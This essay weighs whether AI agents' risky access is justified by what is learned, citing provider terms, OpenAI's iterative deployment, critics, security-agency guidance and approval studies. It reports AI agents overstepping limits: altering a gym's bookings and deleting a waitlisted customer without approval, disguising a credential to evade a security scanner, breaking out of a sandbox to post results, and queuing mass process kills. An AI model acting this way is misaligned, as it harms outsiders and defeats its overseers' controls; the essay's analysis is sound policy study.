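In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had, without its user's approval, changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government agency responsible for cyber security, cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal in a way that conflicts with what the user intended.

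The customer who lost a place on the list got nothing in return. The gym could learn that its booking system had a weakness, but it would have to pay for the repair. The directorate also advises online services to scan their software for weaknesses that agents might exploit, so businesses that never chose to use an agent bear some of the cost of other people's agents.

| Party | What it can lose | What it can learn |
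|---|---|---|
| Customer | Data, revenue and staff time | Where its own systems are fragile, and how far to trust the agent |
| Outsiders | Records, money, privacy or a place in a queue | Usually very little |
| Product maker | Sales and reputation | Which permissions and safeguards to change for all its customers |
| Model developer | Sales and reputation | How the model fails, if the developer gets to see the record |

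Contracts, insurers or courts may later shift some of these losses between parties. Until then, a company deciding on access may leave outsiders' losses out of its calculation. In the running example, 1,000 tasks with free access to a live database bring an expected harm of $100,000 and a learning payoff of up to $120,000. Suppose $40,000 of the harm falls on the company's customers. The company then breaks even if half of the learning needed live access, but the company and its customers together break even only if 83% of it did. If 60% of it did, the company gains $12,000 on average while its customers lose $40,000.

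Blame also affects who learns. TechRadar's opinion piece *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers* discusses a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Engineers had reportedly used Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, with broader permissions than they intended. Amazon blamed user error and said that Kiro usually needs approval from two people before it acts. Amazon both made the tool and suffered the outage, so it had good reason to fix the problem whatever it called the cause. But if an outside customer makes the same mistake, a maker that calls it user error may leave a risky default in place for everyone else.

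### What providers can learn from their customers

A developer can train a model on a customer's near miss only if the developer's terms allow it, and the major providers treat individuals and businesses very differently. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all collect users' conversations to improve their responses, and that users can opt out. The table shows the terms of three providers whose products include coding agents.

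| Provider | Individual plans | Business plans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains on data from Free, Pro and Max users who allow it, including their use of Claude Code | Its 2025 training terms do not apply to commercial plans or the API |
| GitHub Copilot | Trains on data from Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out | Does not use data from Business or Enterprise plans |
| OpenAI | Collects ChatGPT conversations for improvement unless users opt out | Does not train on business or API data by default |

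The Anthropic terms come from Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). GitHub introduced its default on April 24, 2026. OpenAI also promises business customers that only they can use their custom models. API customers can choose to share data, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Other software suppliers may be less restrained in using customers' data. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) reports that standard clauses in business software agreements give AI vendors broad rights to train on customers' source code, financial records and legal documents. A company whose agent works through such software could therefore unintentionally share what it learns with the vendor.

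These terms prevent much of the learning that might justify risky access. Businesses own most of the databases on which an agent could do serious damage, and by default the lessons from their accidents don't go into OpenAI's or GitHub's models. A business can still keep a lesson in its notes, tools and employees' knowledge, but it can't count on its accident making the next model better.

Some organizations also limit what developers can learn from their data. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars employees from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they first turn training off and get written approval. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that Anthropic has begun to let enterprise customers who use these models keep prompts and responses on their own servers.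 That may protect confidential data, but it makes it harder for a developer to search the records for accidents, as Anthropic did with its own test runs.

A ban on training doesn't stop every kind of learning. Customers can report problems, and developers can study how people use a product without training on what they write. GitHub has also trained on realistic data from Microsoft employees' interactions. It says that users then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, though it gives no figures. Using this data raises fewer questions about who bears the risk because Microsoft owns GitHub, so the same corporate group supplied the data, bore any harm to its own code and gained the better model.

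### One lesson for every copy

A developer could object that the split between customers matters little, because one agent's lesson can help every copy. This argument can be strong. In the earlier example with 50 teams, even if only a tenth of the learning needed live access, one trial brought $600,000 of learning against $100,000 of expected harm.

In that example, all 50 teams belonged to the same company. If they were 50 separate companies, the one that ran the trial would bear the whole $100,000 and receive a fiftieth of the benefit, or $12,000, so each would do better to wait for another to go first. The customer's terms may also prevent the lesson from reaching the other companies.

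In Becker's theory, workers pay for their own general training. This suggests that a developer whose model learns a general skill from one customer's accidents should offer that customer a discount or cover some of the losses, because the skill makes the model more useful to every other customer. Copilot's Free plan might count as such a discount, but GitHub also trains by default on data from users of its paid Pro and Pro+ plans. In the example, a developer that expected to gain $600,000 could pay the volunteer's full expected loss and still expect a net gain of $500,000.

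The developer could also take the risk itself. Anthropic uses Claude Code internally with an automated check called auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the check stopped an agent that was trying to end processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs that run together). The agent had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips. The risk was to Anthropic's own work, and Anthropic can now use what it learned to protect all its customers.

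Copying lessons between agents doesn't require dangerous access either. Cursor retrains a shared model on reactions to ordinary coding work, and Jackson and colleagues say the company is exploring versions tailored to particular organizations. A tailored version could keep a customer's specific lessons with that customer, but then a lesson about one company's billing tables would help few other copies. A developer could probably use simulation to teach the lessons that help every copy, such as checking for linked records before a deletion.

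### The case for learning through deployment

The best-known case for releasing AI systems in order to learn from them is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The company argued that experts' predictions about new technology are mostly wrong, so developers need a quick cycle of use and correction. It also argued for releasing gradually stronger systems before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. This would give people and governments time to adapt "while the stakes are relatively low", and nobody would have to get everything right on the first attempt.

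In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* developed this into a principle called iterative deployment. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which would make caution with today's weaker systems practice for that jump. It now expects a continuous series of systems, so it sees using the current one as the way to learn how to make the next one safe.

The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model did things that tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case, when a security scanner blocked its attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, it disguised a login credential to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have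 approved the whole sequence.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows whole sessions and can pause them. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior when OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions with them, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

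This is good evidence that use teaches people things their tests missed. It is weaker evidence for risky access, because OpenAI gave the model to a limited group and watched it. One of the two main examples didn't come from ordinary use. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. A longer test in a better sandbox could have revealed the same persistence.

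That incident also shows that internal use can affect outsiders. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries. Those participants benefited, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed the day after it published its account, harmed outsiders.

### What the critics dispute

*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) collects objections to OpenAI's 2025 statement that critics gave to Fortune or posted publicly. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, says the company already practiced iterative deployment in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one. He doesn't reject the approach, but he objects that OpenAI now treats its caution with GPT-2 as a mistake, and he fears it will keep releasing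 models unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, because experience with one version then applies to the next. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, so experience with them would have suggested that the sandbox was safer than it was. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

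Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Fortune that gradual releases may expose the public to harmful behavior before a developer has dealt with it. He called this "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the industry, called gradual releases an excuse for not testing systems properly in a sandbox first.

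MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that uncertainty about a catastrophe is a reason to wait. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI more capable than people, and the essay expresses its author's own views. It argues that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that might kill everyone, and that they can still reason from what they already know. It also argues that continuous progress can still be fast, since OpenAI expects AI to begin transforming the world within a few years.

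Much of this dispute concerns different kinds of access. MIRI's essay is about superintelligence, where a mistake could be irreversible for everyone. It gives little reason to forbid a coding agent from editing files that have tested backups. OpenAI's argument is strongest for that kind of access, where stakes are low and people can undo mistakes. For models whose risks outweigh their benefits, OpenAI's 2025 statement proposes secure testing, constrained environments and access only for trusted users. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI says it would significantly change its plans if the balance of risks and benefits shifted against deployment.

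Neither side gives much support to a company that lets an agent delete irreplaceable records without supervision. The two sides would still disagree about supervised use of stronger models, mainly over whether what is learned from it will apply to the next model and whether people can recover from any harm the current one does.

Gradual exposure gets people used to agents, but it can make them less careful as well as wiser, so the claim that it helps society adapt also needs some qualification.

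### What governments advise

Six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have published the most detailed official guidance on agents' permissions. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

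One of their invented examples shows how access can become dangerous without anyone deciding to make it so. A company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents begin to rely on the purchasing agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every step.

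To prevent this, the agencies recommend that organizations:

- give an agent only the permissions its task needs, with credentials that expire when the job is done;
- check its authorization at each request, in line with the "zero trust" guidance of NIST, the US standards body;
- require human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records;
- let system designers or operators, and never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

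The agencies do want organizations to learn. They recommend staged access, which they call progressive deployment, and advise taking permissions back after failures. But they give learning as a reason to restrict access until users understand the agent's limitations, never as a benefit that could offset harm. For training the agent, they recommend simulated environments where it can learn the consequences of its actions without doing real damage. In later advice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

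This guidance comes from security agencies, which have more reason to worry about accidents than about lost productivity. A company that already uses agents on its production systems may find it unrealistic to limit the agents to low-risk tasks. It can still follow the rules on approval and permissions, which would have been relevant to all three database deletions.

### How users widen access in practice

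People already widen agents' autonomy as they gain experience, usually without a formal plan. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the agent's next stop.)

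Anthropic infers that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be a sensible way to supervise code edits, but interrupting an agent after it has deleted a backup doesn't restore the backup. The figures also compare people who have used the product for different lengths of time. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped before reaching 750 sessions, which would make experience seem to increase trust more than it does.

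Most of what agents do is less dangerous than this. In a sample of nearly a million actions through Anthropic's API, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, although some may have been part of tests.

Asking a person to approve every action isn't a reliable alternative. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier model sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 89% of the same commands.

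The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a real database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agent work for longer. But even if real engineers were several times as careful, they would stop a much smaller share of harmful actions than the reviewer in the running example, who stopped nine in ten.

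At 13.6%, the expected harm with approval would be $86,400 and the net value $16,600, slightly less than the $20,000 for free access. A check that stopped 89% at the same cost would raise the net value to $92,000. These figures hold only if the classifier does as well on the company's own hazards as on Anthropic's dangerous commands. It may do worse, because it can't tell from a command to delete inactive accounts that some of them have unpaid invoices.

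Reviewers seem to do better when they have fewer, more important decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. So a company might let a classifier handle routine commands and have an engineer study each plan that touches the live database. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

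### Staged access as a compromise

Both OpenAI and the security agencies favor some form of staged access, which resembles the way hospitals give trainees more independence. But a senior surgeon decides when a trainee is ready, whereas a Claude Code user can grant more autonomy by changing a setting. The user may do so out of familiarity with the agent rather than evidence that it is ready. Someone who has approved 500 harmless requests has learned that requests are usually harmless, but that is a poor reason to stop reading them.

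An agent could pass every stage and still cause a rare disaster later, so at every stage a company also needs limits that don't depend on the agent's record, such as backups the agent can't reach and a delay before deletions become permanent.

The company also needs a way to return an agent to tighter limits. Claude Code's auto mode does this in a simple way, by going back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The security agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A change of model should also trigger these restrictions.

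TechRadar's opinion piece argues that an agent must earn production access through tests and reviews, and that an agent with more autonomy needs tighter logging and auditing. Users tend to check an agent less as they give it more autonomy, as people often do with an employee who has been promoted. A company can instead require fewer approvals for actions it knows how to undo and spend the time it saves on monitoring.

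Staged access is a good compromise mainly because it depends so little on the argument that the learning justifies the risk. The agent's early mistakes are small and reversible, so the company loses little whether or not it learns anything from the agent's early work.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list and the Philadelphia police who received Claude's false tip never agreed to take part in anyone's learning. Patients treated by trainees are usually in a better position, because they know they are in a hospital, can ask who will operate, and have a senior doctor responsible for their care. They may also have benefited from doctors who learned on earlier patients.

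A defender of risky access could reply that people already accept risks from strangers' inexperience. For example, nobody asks other road users to consent to a learner driver. But supervision and insurance limit that risk, and nearly everyone on the road was once a learner or depends on people who were. Outsiders could similarly accept some risk from agents if companies supervised the agents, compensated anyone they harmed, and passed on the lessons. The gym customer's case met none of these conditions, as far as the published account shows.

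Consent matters most when learning is the main reason for the access. A person may reasonably tolerate some risk from an agent that makes a useful service cheaper. It is harder to justify imposing that risk to learn something, especially if a sandbox test could have shown the same thing.

### Junior staff as the alternative

Training a person has benefits that the break-even test leaves out. A junior engineer gains a career and may later train others. In *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, Kent Beck argues that speeding up one developer's learning also speeds up the learning of everyone that developer eventually helps. An agent's notes can spread faster, but they don't produce the next generation of engineers who can tell when an agent is wrong.

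Agents and juniors may also compete for the same work. The security agencies recommend giving agents repetitive, low-risk tasks, which are often what a company would choose for a beginner. Beck says some companies have already responded to AI by slowing hiring, dismissing juniors or canceling internships. Senior engineers who spend their days checking agents' proposals have less time to teach.

Beck thinks these companies are making a mistake. Used well, AI can help a junior learn faster, for example by cutting a three-hour search for the right programming interface to a twenty-minute comparison of options. The saved time has to go into learning, such as looking for a simpler solution or testing the limits of the code. Beck argues from experience, and his figures for how much faster juniors become productive are illustrations. They don't show whether companies will hire more juniors or give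 them that time.

The displacement objection applies to an agent's work in general, since a sandboxed agent can also take over a beginner's tasks. But it weakens the claim that access is worthwhile for its lessons. If the 1,000 database tasks would otherwise have trained a junior engineer, the company should count that engineer's lost learning against what is learned from the agent's access. It could preserve some of the training by having a junior and a senior engineer review the agent's plans together. The junior would see real requests and hear why the senior rejects a plan, and the agent would still need permission to access the database.
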